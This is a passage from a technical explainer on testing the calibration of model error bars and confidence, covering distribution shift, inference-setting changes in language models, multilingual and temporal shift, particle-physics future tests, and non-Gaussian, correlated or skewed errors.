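- an ensemble of networks trained to differ from each other.

As described earlier, all four passed inside the training range and failed once the researchers added test points from outside it. The wider test still included the inside points, so its combined result understates the failure outside the range. For example, if 70% of test points are inside with 95% coverage and 30% are outside with 50% coverage, overall coverage is 81.5%. A tester should therefore report coverage for the outside points separately.

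The four methods also gave visibly different error bars outside the training range, although they had agreed inside it. Agreement between methods on held-out data is therefore weak evidence that any of them will work elsewhere. The conformal guarantee doesn't apply outside the range, because points from a new range are not exchangeable with the calibration points. The end of the training range is at least obvious for a one-dimensional curve, but photographs and text have no such clear boundary.

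### Changed settings with unchanged data

A model can lose its calibration even when the questions and its training stay the same. Companies that run language models often change the temperature, which controls how concentrated the output probabilities are, or the quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely to save memory. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested how these changes affect conformal prediction sets.

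In the earlier multiple-choice example, the model gave the four options probabilities of 70%, 20%, 7% and 3%, and the calibration data had set a cutoff of 15%, so the prediction set was A and B. Suppose those probabilities came from a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100%, which gives 91%, 7%, 1% and 0.2%. With the old cutoff, the set contains only A. Questions like this one now count as misses when the right answer is the model's second choice, even though the model ranks the options in the same order as before.

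Doula and Mühlhäuser tested eight small language models, with up to about 7 billion parameters, on four datasets. They combined three levels of precision (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) with temperatures of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, for a total of 12 configurations. In the main test, the models ran at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5, with a coverage target of 90%. The researchers set the cutoff using either that configuration or one of the other 11. Averaged over the eight models, coverage was:

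| Dataset | Same configuration | Average of the other 11 | Worst of the other 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 (topic classification) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions (phone commands) | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The effect was severe on the exam questions and slight on the phone commands. On DBPedia-14, one model's average coverage with a mismatched cutoff was even above the target, at 94.6%. A test on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how much a change of settings will matter on another.

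Temperature probably caused most of the loss in the main test. Nine of the 11 mismatched configurations had a higher temperature than the one in use, and a cutoff set at a higher temperature tends to exclude too many answers at a lower one. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that temperature and quantization can each cause failures on its own. But their averages over one setting include cutoffs from configurations that differ in both temperature and quantization, so they can't separate the two effects.

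Pooling calibration data from all 12 configurations raised coverage on MMLU-Pro to only 68.6%. A pooled cutoff should reach 90% coverage on average if all the configurations are used equally often, but coverage can fall far below 90% for any one of them.

The researchers also tested two more cautious methods. The simpler one calibrates each configuration separately and always uses the most inclusive cutoff, which guarantees at least 90% average coverage for every configuration on the list. On MMLU-Pro, it had 92% coverage. Its sets averaged 7.5 answers, compared with 7.1 for the correctly matched cutoff. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so even the matched sets excluded few answers.

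The other method uses the model's probabilities to estimate which configurations could be in use, then applies the most inclusive cutoff among them. It is even more cautious because it allows for errors in both steps. Coverage was 97%, with 8.6 answers per set. For two of the models, the sets contained about 9.5 answers and almost always included the correct one, which suggests that they included nearly every option. Neither method protects against configurations the tester left out.

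### Image classifiers

Research on image classifiers long suggested that distribution shift worsens overconfidence. In a large 2019 comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty, Ovadia and colleagues found that the estimates deteriorate under shift, and this finding became a standard reference.

Some newer classifiers behave differently. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent designs (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin Transformer) on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. Ninety-five of the shifted versions applied one of 19 kinds of corruption at one of five strengths. The other two were ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, and ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are especially difficult for classifiers.

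On the original ImageNet test images, the newer models were more accurate than the older ones, but they were underconfident and therefore less well calibrated. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. As the corruptions became stronger, average ECE rose for the older models and fell for the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, ECE also rose for the older models, by 0.016 to 0.051, and fell for the newer ones, by 0.022 to 0.037.

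This doesn't mean that the newer models respond correctly to shift, because confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in both groups, though by less in the newer models. Suppose a model has 77% confidence and 86% accuracy on familiar images, and 72% confidence and 78% accuracy on shifted ones. Its confidence falls by 5 points and its accuracy by 8, so it moves towards overconfidence. But its ECE improves from 0.09 to 0.06, because it started out underconfident. A larger shift could make the same model overconfident. Only the signed gap between confidence and accuracy, or the sign of the pull, shows the direction of this change.

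In Hekler and colleagues' tests, some newer models became slightly overconfident under shift, but ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even when the shift was severe. On ImageNet-A, the newer models' expected calibration error (ECE) stayed about the same even though their accuracy dropped sharply.

The pattern on ImageNet also did not hold for medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to four kinds: X-rays, ultrasound, skin photographs and retinal scans. Both old and new designs of convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring pixels, were better calibrated than transformers on all four. A hospital that chose a model by its calibration on ImageNet could easily choose one that is less well calibrated on medical images.

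### Vision-language models

A vision-language model can classify images without examples from the dataset by matching each image to written descriptions of the classes. These "zero-shot" classifiers can be quite well calibrated on unfamiliar images. *M-PFT* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.039 for an uncorrected zero-shot model on four shifted versions of ImageNet: newly collected photographs, black-and-white sketches, artistic renderings and the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A.

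Calibration error varies by subject, which an average doesn't show. In *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), zero-shot ECE averaged 0.044 over ten specialised datasets but ranged from 0.016 for general objects to 0.091 for satellite images. Calibration was reasonable even on the dataset with the lowest accuracy, where accuracy was 36% and ECE was 0.066.

These models output a probability for each class, and models that instead write their confidence as text can do much worse. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a small experiment with Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. Ferdous showed it 100 food photographs and asked it to choose among four dishes and state its confidence. He then degraded the photographs in six ways, each at three strengths, to imitate the faults of phone cameras.

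Average stated confidence was between 87% and 90% in all 19 conditions, including the original photographs. Accuracy varied far more:

| Photographs | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Approximate pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 99% | −3 |
| Strong glare | 87–90% | 87% | 0 to +1 |
| Severe low light | 87% | 22% | +19 |

The pulls are calculated from the published averages, assuming that every answer in a condition had the same confidence. The model's stated confidence barely changed between conditions, but it was underconfident on clear photographs, seemed calibrated in strong glare only by coincidence, and was extremely overconfident in severe low light. Accuracy in severe low light was no better than the 25% expected from guessing, so the right confidence would also have been about 25%.

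The probability the model gave to its own answer tokens was more useful than its stated confidence under mild degradation, where it was usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. But it fell by only 6 points in severe low light, where its ECE was 0.61, almost as bad as the 0.65 for stated confidence. The accuracy of a second small model, SmolVLM, also fell in low light, from 97% to 42%, while its token probabilities changed little.

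Qwen2-VL's accuracy stayed at 87% or higher under the other five kinds of degradation, including blur and heavy compression, so a tester who had tried only those would have missed the failure. The experiment used one dataset and one prompt for each model, and Ferdous warns that the prompt may have encouraged Qwen2-VL to state 90% confidence.

Larger models have shown a similar problem, at least in earlier versions. Ferdous cites a 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues, who tested GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus on images with noise, blur or compression. ECE rose as the corruption got stronger, and the models were overconfident throughout. Models that declined to answer more often were better calibrated, but Ferdous's multiple-choice test did not allow models to decline.

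### Language models on new subjects

A language model that is well calibrated in one subject may be poorly calibrated in another. Models tend to be more overconfident on harder subjects, a pattern called the hard-easy effect, which Michael and colleagues measured.

The most accurate model does not always give the best confidence estimates. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, July 2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions in four categories: spatial reasoning, high-precision mathematics, word lookup and questions that nobody could answer from the information given. In the last category, the right confidence is the chance of guessing correctly, so a model that usually states 90% confidence will do badly.

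Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, both 0.103, but the Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Several reasonably accurate models scored worse than someone who guesses at random and states the correct odds of being right. With four options, that person would state 25% every time and score 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. An overconfident model that is right 60% of the time but always states 95% would do worse, scoring about 0.36.

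### Other languages

Most of the evidence suggests that language models' confident answers are less reliable in languages other than English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) measured how often answers that expressed strong certainty were wrong. For GPT-4o, the figure was 15% over all the languages tested. It was lowest in English, at 11%, and was 18% in Mandarin. For Llama 3.1, the overall figures were 39% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 49% for the 8-billion-parameter one, and strongly worded answers were not significantly more accurate than hedged ones.

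These are error rates rather than calibration errors, because a phrase such as "I'm certain" doesn't correspond to an exact probability. Still, a reader who trusts such phrases equally in both languages will be wrong more often in Mandarin.

Numerical confidence can be far off in languages with little training text. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports ECE values between 0.27 and 0.39 for low-resource languages on a translated version of MMLU:

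| Model | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.27 | 35% |
| Phi | 0.30 | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 18% |
| Mistral | 0.39 | 15% |

The questions have four options, so the two lowest accuracies are below the 25% expected from guessing. Some responses may not have been valid choices, and if so, part of the apparent overconfidence comes from a failure to follow the format. A tester has to compare each model's results with its results on the same questions in English to find how much the language contributes.

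Training in one set of languages can also affect calibration in others. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning left models significantly miscalibrated in low-resource languages absent from the tuning data. Testing calibration only in English before and after tuning would not reveal this.

A model's stated confidence can change when the language changes. In *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026), models judged how difficult texts were to read and stated their confidence, which averaged 0.81 for English texts and 0.77 for non-English ones on a scale up to 1. Lower performance did not fully explain the difference, so the models may have been relatively underconfident on some non-English texts. But their confidence stayed high on Greek textbooks, where they performed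 poorly. The 0.04 drop is in the right direction, but it is too small if accuracy falls by much more.

### Later dates

The right answer to a question can change over time, and more accurate knowledge of the past can't solve this problem. Suppose a model answers 400 questions about current office-holders and company leaders with 90% confidence in each answer, and would have been right on 90% of them at its knowledge cutoff. A year later, 20% of the right answers have changed, and the model gets all of those questions wrong. If it is still right on 90% of the other 320, it gets 288 right, or 72% of the total, and the pull is (360 − 288) / 6 = 12.

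Under concept shift, the correct answers change, but nothing in the wording of the questions reveals it. A model could lower its confidence by accounting for how much time has passed since its training cutoff and how often the relevant facts change, but a test on questions from before the cutoff would not show whether it does.

Direct evidence for language models is limited. QuantSightBench found coverage below nominal for events after the models' cutoffs, but separating the effect of time from the difficulty of forecasting would require a matched set of earlier questions. Asking the same kind of question about successive months before and after the cutoff would test this more clearly, as long as the tester removes questions whose answers leaked into later training.

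### The future test

Particle physicists have a more developed way to test predictions against later data, called the future test. They fit a model to older measurements and use it to predict newer ones. Cruz-Martinez, Forte and Nocera (2021), in *Future tests of parton distributions*, explain why the NNPDF collaboration needs future tests as well as closure tests. A closure test in a region without data requires an invented truth, and nobody knows whether it resembles the real one. A fitting method may have built-in assumptions that agree with the invented truth but not with nature. A future test avoids this problem by using real measurements from a later experiment.

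The researchers made one fit to the 2,070 measurements in their "pre-HERA" set, roughly what physicists had around 1993. Another added 1,273 measurements, mostly from HERA, to represent the situation around 2010, before data from the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). They then calculated the average squared difference between prediction and measurement, first in units of the experimental error and then with the fit's own uncertainty included. (The full calculation also allows for correlations between errors.)

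| Fit | Later data | Experimental errors only | Fit's uncertainty included | Full fit to all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-HERA | HERA and Tevatron | 23.1 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| Pre-HERA | LHC | 23.1 | 1.38 | 1.29 |
| Pre-LHC | LHC | 3.30 | 1.30 | 1.29 |

The last column uses only experimental errors and shows how well a fit to all the data describes the same measurements. The future tests came very close to those values once they included the fit's uncertainty. If we ignore correlations, the drop from 23.1 to 1.22 requires prediction error bars about four times as large as the experimental errors. Error bars that were much too large would have brought the result well below 1.

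The error bars of these fits therefore grew by about the right amount outside the range of the data, unlike those of the methods in the curve-fitting experiment. One set of HERA measurements differed from the pre-HERA predictions by an average squared error of 44.2, which fell to 1.29 when the fit's uncertainty was included. The fit also predicted the steep rise in the number of low-momentum gluons that surprised physicists when HERA discovered it, though with a very large uncertainty.

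Cruz-Martinez and colleagues accept that this result is not evidence that anyone could have predicted the rise in 1993, because the researchers had tuned the method on data that included the later measurements. They consider passing a future test necessary but not sufficient, because reliable predictions in a new region may require information that no current dataset contains. A language model trained on text up to 2026 has the same advantage when it is asked to pretend the year is 2020.

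A stricter test uses measurements that the fits have never included. *Parton distributions confront LHC Run II data* (Chiefa, Costantini and colleagues, 2025) compared several groups' parton distributions with newer LHC measurements and with jet data from HERA. The comparison excluded data already used in the fits, apart from one reanalysis of older collisions.

Results based on different groups' parton distributions can differ by more than their stated uncertainties. In an ATLAS measurement of the strength of the strong force, the stated uncertainty from parton distributions was 0.0005, but switching between two groups' distributions changed the result by about 0.002. At least one of the stated uncertainties was probably too small for this measurement.

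Chiefa and colleagues accounted for experimental errors, missing terms in the theoretical calculation, and uncertainty in both the parton distributions and the strength of the strong force. With these included, NNPDF4.0 predicted the new data about as well as the other groups' distributions, despite its smaller error bars. That is encouraging, but where the other sources of error are large, the test can't determine precisely whether the parton error bars are the right size.

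## Where Gaussian error assumptions fail

A tester can calculate a pull from the stated confidence and the outcome alone, but converting it to a probability usually requires assuming that the errors are Gaussian. Under that assumption, a pull beyond ±3 occurs once in 370 cases and a pull beyond ±5 once in 1.7 million. Real errors often aren't Gaussian, and a tester who doesn't notice may reject a calibrated model or pass an overconfident one.

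| Problem | Symptom | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Few expected errors | Fewer than about five wrong answers expected | Exact binomial test |
| Heavy tails | Most pulls small, a few enormous | Coverage at several levels and a count of extreme pulls |
| Mixed quality of error bars | Width near 1 overall but not within groups | Separate widths for each group |
| Related questions | Pulls of whole groups too spread out | Larger standard deviation |
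| Bounded or skewed answers | Misses mostly on one side | Separate counts of misses above and below |
| Answers of very different sizes | A few large quantities dominate | Logarithms |

### Few expected errors

Suppose a model gives 200 answers at 99% confidence and gets 5 wrong. The expected number of errors is 2, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.99 × 0.01) = 1.41, so the pull is (5 − 2) / 1.41 = 2.1. A Gaussian variable exceeds that value 1.7% of the time, so this looks like fairly good evidence of overconfidence.

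An exact binomial test doesn't need the Gaussian. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability of exactly k errors is

P(k) = 200! / (k! × (200 − k)!) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

| Errors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 13.4% | 27.1% | 27.2% | 18.1% | 9.0% | 5.2% |

The chance of five or more errors is 5.2%, three times the Gaussian figure. The number of errors can't fall below 0 but can rise far above the expected 2, so the distribution has a longer upper tail. The Gaussian also treats the count as continuous. Starting the tail at 4.5 errors instead of 5 corrects for this but gives 3.8%, which is still too low.

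Underconfidence is even harder to detect at this level. A calibrated model has a 13.4% chance of a perfect score on 200 answers, and the test would need 299 answers to bring that chance below 5%.

The accuracy of the Gaussian depends more on the expected number of errors than on the number of answers. A batch of 200 answers at 99% has 2 expected errors, the same as 20 answers at 90%. For the 400 held-out answers at 90%, with 40 expected errors, the Gaussian gives a 9% chance of 48 or more errors, and the exact figure is 11%. If the stated confidences differ, the tester can draw artificial grades from them, as in a closure test, and count how often they contain at least as many errors as the real grades. With 10,000 runs, an estimated probability near 5% has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points.

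#### The central limit theorem in small tests

Most error bars on benchmark scores rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approaches a Gaussian. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this approximation on small simulated benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 sets of results for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. Even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval (the observed accuracy plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

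The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers to see how much the score varies, also had low coverage. Wilson intervals had good coverage at every test size, and so did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely. The usual interval for the difference between two accuracies also had coverage far below its stated level in small tests, which matters when comparing held-out with shifted data.

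For 195 right answers out of 200, three methods give the following results:

| Method | 95% interval for the accuracy |
|---|---|
| Usual formula | 95.3% to 99.7% |
| Wilson | 94.3% to 98.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson (exact binomial) | 94.3% to 99.2% |

The Wilson interval just excludes the model's claim of 99%, while the exact interval includes it. A Wilson interval contains the accuracies for which the pull is within ±1.96, so it has the same fault as the pull when few errors are expected. Its coverage in the simulations is good on average, but that average is taken over the whole range of accuracies, few of them near 99%. Bowyer and colleagues find the exact interval wider than necessary in general, but it is the safer choice for testing very high confidence.

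### Heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if very large errors are much more common than in a Gaussian with the same standard deviation. The usual model is Student's t distribution, in which the degrees of freedom, ν, set how heavy the tails are. It approaches a Gaussian as ν grows. When ν is 3 and x is large, errors bigger than 2x are only about eight times rarer than errors bigger than x.

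Suppose a model's pulls follow a Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. They pass the width test, but their coverage is wrong at most levels:

| Nominal coverage | 50% | 68% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical coverage | 67% | 82% | 93% | 96% | 98% |

Most errors are smaller than the error bars imply, so intervals of one error bar on each side contain the truth 82% of the time. Coverage is almost right at 95%, so a tester who checked only that level would probably find nothing wrong. But errors beyond five error bars occur about once in 300 cases instead of once in 1.7 million. The tester would need about 900 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The easiest symptom to spot is that half the distance between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the pulls is 0.69, well below their standard deviation of 1.

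Heavy tails also make the width harder to measure. In general, a width w measured from n pulls has a standard error of about

w × √((κ − 1) / 4n)

where κ, the kurtosis, is the average fourth power of the pulls after scaling them to mean 0 and width 1. A Gaussian has κ = 3, which gives the earlier formula, w/√(2n). A Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom has κ = 9, which doubles the standard error. With 4 or fewer degrees of freedom, κ is infinite and the formula fails however many cases there are.

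#### Calibration tests on chemical predictions

Pernot (2024), in *Negative impact of heavy-tailed uncertainty and error distributions*, examined nine published datasets in which machine-learning models predicted chemical and physical properties with error bars. The datasets had 2,040 to 13,885 cases each, and other researchers had already corrected the error bars. Student's t distributions with 0.8 to 10 degrees of freedom described the errors well in eight of the nine datasets.

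He compared two tests of the average size of the error bars. One checks whether the average squared pull is 1, and the other checks whether the root-mean-square error equals the root-mean-square error bar. The two tests gave opposite results on five of the nine datasets.

A single large error bar can cause such a conflict. Suppose 99 predictions have error bars of 1 and errors of 1, and one more has an error bar of 20 and an error of 5. The average squared pull is 0.99, so the error bars seem fine. But the root-mean-square error is 1.1 and the root-mean-square error bar is 2.2, which suggests the error bars are twice as large as they should be. Pernot recommends the average squared pull because it is less sensitive to extreme error bars.

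Neither method is reliable when the pulls themselves have heavy tails. Pernot simulated 1,000 calibrated datasets of 5,000 cases each and tested them with 95% bootstrap intervals, which should wrongly reject about 5% of them. When the pulls had 3 degrees of freedom, both methods rejected over 30%. The bootstrap only reuses errors already in the sample, so if the sample lacks the rare huge ones, the interval is too narrow and too low.

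Pernot suggests a quick check before any such test. The tester squares the pulls, subtracts the median of the squares from their mean, and divides the result by the squares' average distance from their median. Gaussian pulls give about 0.64, and he advises caution when the value is above 0.8. Two of the nine datasets exceeded 0.8. For such data, he suggests that models give intervals or full distributions instead of error bars, so that testers can check coverage directly.

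Simulation doesn't always solve the problem either. If a model gives only an error bar, the tester has to choose a distribution for the simulated errors. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, found that some popular statistics depend too strongly on this choice, including the correlation between error size and error bar, and the expected normalized calibration error, which averages the relative gap between typical errors and typical error bars over bins. A model could therefore pass or fail because of the distribution the tester assumed.

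#### Disagreements between scientific measurements

Heavy tails are common in human science too. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and comparisons between laboratories. For every pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by the combined uncertainty, √(u₁² + u₂²). Differences larger than a given number of combined uncertainties should be as rare as in the first row of this table:

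| Differences larger than | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 32% | 4.6% | 0.27% | 0.00006% |
| Student's t, ν = 3, width 1 | 18% | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Medicine | 47% | 18% | 7.4% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 7.5% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 58% | 35% | 23% | 12% |

Student's t distributions with about 2 to 3 degrees of freedom fitted the data far better than a Gaussian. Besides the heavy tails, many of the stated uncertainties must have been too small, because even differences larger than one combined uncertainty were too common. Heavy tails alone would make moderate errors rarer at a fixed width. In particle physics, an interval had to extend 3.7 combined uncertainties on each side to contain 95% of the differences, instead of the 1.96 expected for a Gaussian.

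The laboratory comparisons did worst. The laboratories didn't know the expected answer or one another's results, so their results may be less biased than those of researchers elsewhere, who may look harder for mistakes when a result disagrees with earlier ones. Bailey attributes large disagreements mostly to mistakes and unknown effects. At CERN's LEP collider, for example, electric currents from local trains leaked into the beam pipe and disturbed the magnetic field, and for years nobody thought to look for them. Similarly, a model's error bar is unlikely to cover a source of error that never appeared in its training data.

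### Mixtures of good and bad error bars

As described earlier, error bars that are too large can offset others that are too small in the overall pull width. If half the pulls have a width of 0.5 and half have a width of 1.32, for example, the overall width is 1.00. Coverage shows the problem more clearly:

| Nominal coverage | Half with width 0.5 | Half with width 1.32 | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
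| 68% | 95% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 100% | 86% | 93% |
| 99% | 100% | 95% | 97% |

The combined pulls look like a sample with moderately heavy tails, as expected, since a Student's t distribution is a mixture of Gaussians with a particular spread of widths. A histogram of the pulls therefore can't be used to distinguish a model whose error bars vary in quality from one that makes occasional large errors.

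Checking the width within groups can tell the two apart, but it doesn't always explain the tails. Pernot sorted each of his datasets into 20 groups by the size of the error bar, and the pulls within the groups had tails about as heavy as before. The size of the error bar therefore didn't explain the tails, though some other grouping might have.

#### Gaussian pulls in some subsets

In *Know What You Don't Flow*, Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026) found large differences between subsets in networks that generate artificial particle collisions. Such a network learns a probability density, which describes how likely each kind of collision is. They also trained it to give an error bar for that density.

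The first test used a two-dimensional example with a known true density. With 10% Gaussian noise added to the training targets, the pulls followed a standard Gaussian both overall and in every slice of the data. Without noise, the pull distribution had symmetric peaks on either side of zero, but its width was still about 1. The network had a small, consistent error at each point and had learned the size of that error as its error bar, as the large ensembles in the earlier amplitude study did.

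Next, they simulated 100,000 collisions that each produced a pair of top quarks, and used 80,000 for training and validation. The network learned from an approximate density that a classifier had corrected to match the simulation. When the approximation came from a briefly trained network, the pulls were nearly Gaussian overall. They were also Gaussian for the 1% and 5% of collisions with the largest combined mass of the two quarks, where training data were scarce and random errors dominated. For the 1% and 5% with the smallest mass, the pulls had heavier tails.

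A second approximation ignored the correlations between the angles at which particles emerge. The pulls then had a sharp peak and long tails, both overall and at the lowest and highest masses. They were still centred on zero with a typical width of about 1, so checking only the centre and width would not have shown that they were not Gaussian.

Coverage curves were furthest from nominal in the subsets with the most lopsided pulls. Symmetric heavy tails had little effect on the curves. A coverage curve runs from 0 to 100%, so a fall from 99% to 98% is barely visible, even though it doubles the number of misses. If rare large errors matter, the tester should count them separately.

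### Related questions

Ten questions about one passage don't provide ten independent tests of a model. Suppose m answers have the same variance v, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of their total is

mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. For 1,000 questions in groups of 10 with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, it is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the questions carry as much information as 1,000 / 3.7 ≈ 270 independent ones. If a model with 90% stated confidence gets 880 right, the ordinary pull is 20 / √90 = 2.1. Dividing by √3.7 reduces it to 1.1, which is not good evidence of overconfidence.

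Adding new passages is more useful than adding questions about the same ones, which doesn't help much. Doubling the number of questions per passage to 20 raises the total to 2,000 but the effective number only to about 300. With 100 passages, the effective number can never exceed 100 / 0.3 ≈ 333.

For a calibration test, the correlation that matters is between the gaps pᵢ − yᵢ. If a passage is hard and the model lowers its confidence on every question about it, the grades will be correlated but the gaps may not be. A tester can check whether the gaps are correlated by computing one pull for each group of questions. With a design effect of 3.7, these group pulls have a width of √3.7 ≈ 1.9 instead of 1.

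#### Maths templates and software repositories

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect with a small maths model and GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many variants of each school maths problem from a template. Every test had 100 problems, but the number of templates differed:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Coverage of 95% intervals assuming independence | Coverage after resampling whole templates |
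|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.7 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.9 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.6 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.2 points | 51% | 85% |

With 10 templates, the usual interval missed the true score about half the time. Resampling whole templates helped, but 10 templates are too few to show how much templates vary. Qiu instead used separate questions to estimate the correlation at 0.74, then widened the interval by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.74) ≈ 2.8, which raised coverage for 10 templates to 93%. With the same correction, coverage reached only 76% when the score counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right, so the correction needs checking for each kind of score.

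Even weak correlation within groups can make intervals cover too little. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in 12 software repositories, and the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. But with 40 tasks from two repositories, resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage. With one repository it gave 0%, because there were no others to resample. Intervals widened using data from earlier models covered about 94%.

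Qiu also shows that high correlation within groups isn't always a problem. In a set of 500 maths problems, grouping by subject and difficulty gave a correlation of 0.40. When every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, intervals that assumed independence had 99% coverage. Intervals only need correcting for groups that could differ if someone repeated the test.

In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of grouped questions, standard errors that allowed for the groups were still too low on small tests. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy had the right coverage at every test size.

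#### Repeated answers to one question

The strongest correlation is between a model's answers to the same question. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. They measured each error as the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the answer to the true value, so an answer ten times too large has an error of 1.

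For a typical model, 90.6% of the variance came from errors that all its answers to a question shared. Thirty answers to a question were therefore equivalent to 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) = 1.1 independent ones, and averaging them reduced the typical error by only 1.7%. Each model answered each question about 350 times. Those 185,000 answers were equivalent to only about 580 independent ones, so a tester who counted them all as independent would overstate the sample size by a factor of about 300.

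The spread of repeated answers is also a poor error bar. If 90.6% of the variance is shared, the spread within a question reflects only the other 9.4%. An error bar based on that spread would be about √0.094 ≈ 0.31 times the size it should be, even before allowing for any overall bias.

Using different models gives few independent answers, because the models tended to make similar errors on the same questions. Single answers from different models had a correlation of 0.59, which makes 30 of them equivalent to about 1.7 independent answers. Possible causes include similar training text and mistakes in the answer key, though removing suspected mistakes changed the shared errors by only about 5%.

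### Skewed, bounded and many-scaled answers

Many quantities can't be negative, and their errors are often larger in one direction. Suppose waiting times at a clinic follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, and therefore a standard deviation of 10 minutes. A model fitted to this distribution, with no information to distinguish one visit from another, predicts 10 minutes for every visit with an error bar of 10. The pulls have a mean of 0 and a width of 1, as they should.

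A tester who assumes a Gaussian would turn this into a 90% interval from −6 to 26 minutes. That interval contains 93% of waiting times, close to the intended 90%, but all the misses are above it, 7% of cases instead of the expected 5%. Counting misses on each side separately reveals this skew. The 68% interval, from 0 to 20 minutes, contains 86%. Waits longer than an hour, five error bars above the prediction, occur once in 400 visits. The correct 90% interval runs from 0.5 to 30 minutes, and a model can state those limits directly instead of giving an error bar.

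#### When logarithms help

Logarithms help when a model tends to be wrong by a multiplicative factor. If its estimates are equally likely to be twice or half the truth, the errors are skewed on a linear scale but symmetric on a logarithmic one. A 5% overestimate is an error of 0.049 in natural logarithms, so the choice of scale hardly matters for errors of a few percent.

Logarithms can also create skew. An error that is equally likely to be 40% up or 40% down becomes +0.34 or −0.51. Logarithms overcorrect the waiting times, moving the long tail from the high side to the low side. They don't work for zero or negative values, and they make little sense for dates, where an error of 50 years would look tiny because the year is a large number. For percentages, a better choice is the logarithm of the odds, which treats values near 0% and 100% alike. Going from 98% to 99.5%, for example, multiplies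 the odds by about four.

Butter and colleagues used logarithms for the top-quark collisions because the density varied over several orders of magnitude. When they added 5% to 40% noise as a check, the network's error bars grew by the right amount on the logarithmic scale.

Errors can have heavy tails even on a log scale. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, the median error was about 1.9 orders of magnitude, but the mean was 3.7 and the largest was 142. They capped errors at 5 orders of magnitude so that a few absurd answers wouldn't determine the result. A calibration test should also report how often such answers occur.

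The errors also depended on the size of the true answer. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, typically switching from one to the other at around two million. Even the best possible estimates would show some of this pattern, for the same reason that the sensor estimates in the previous section moved towards the training average.

### When errors add up to a Gaussian

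The central limit theorem suggests that Gaussian error bars should work when an error is the sum of many small, independent errors of similar size. With n such errors, the skewness of the sum shrinks as 1/√n and its excess kurtosis as 1/n. For example, the total of ten independent waiting times is only about a third as skewed as a single waiting time.

Bahl, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Trust Learned Loop Amplitudes*, tested this idea on neural networks. They trained networks to add up between one and five random numbers and to give an error bar for the total. With few inputs, the error bars were too large. With more inputs, the pulls came closer to a standard Gaussian, though their tails remained too heavy. The pulls also became more Gaussian for amplitudes of collisions that produce a Z boson and gluons, as the number of gluons rose from one to four and the number of variables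 from 2 to 11.

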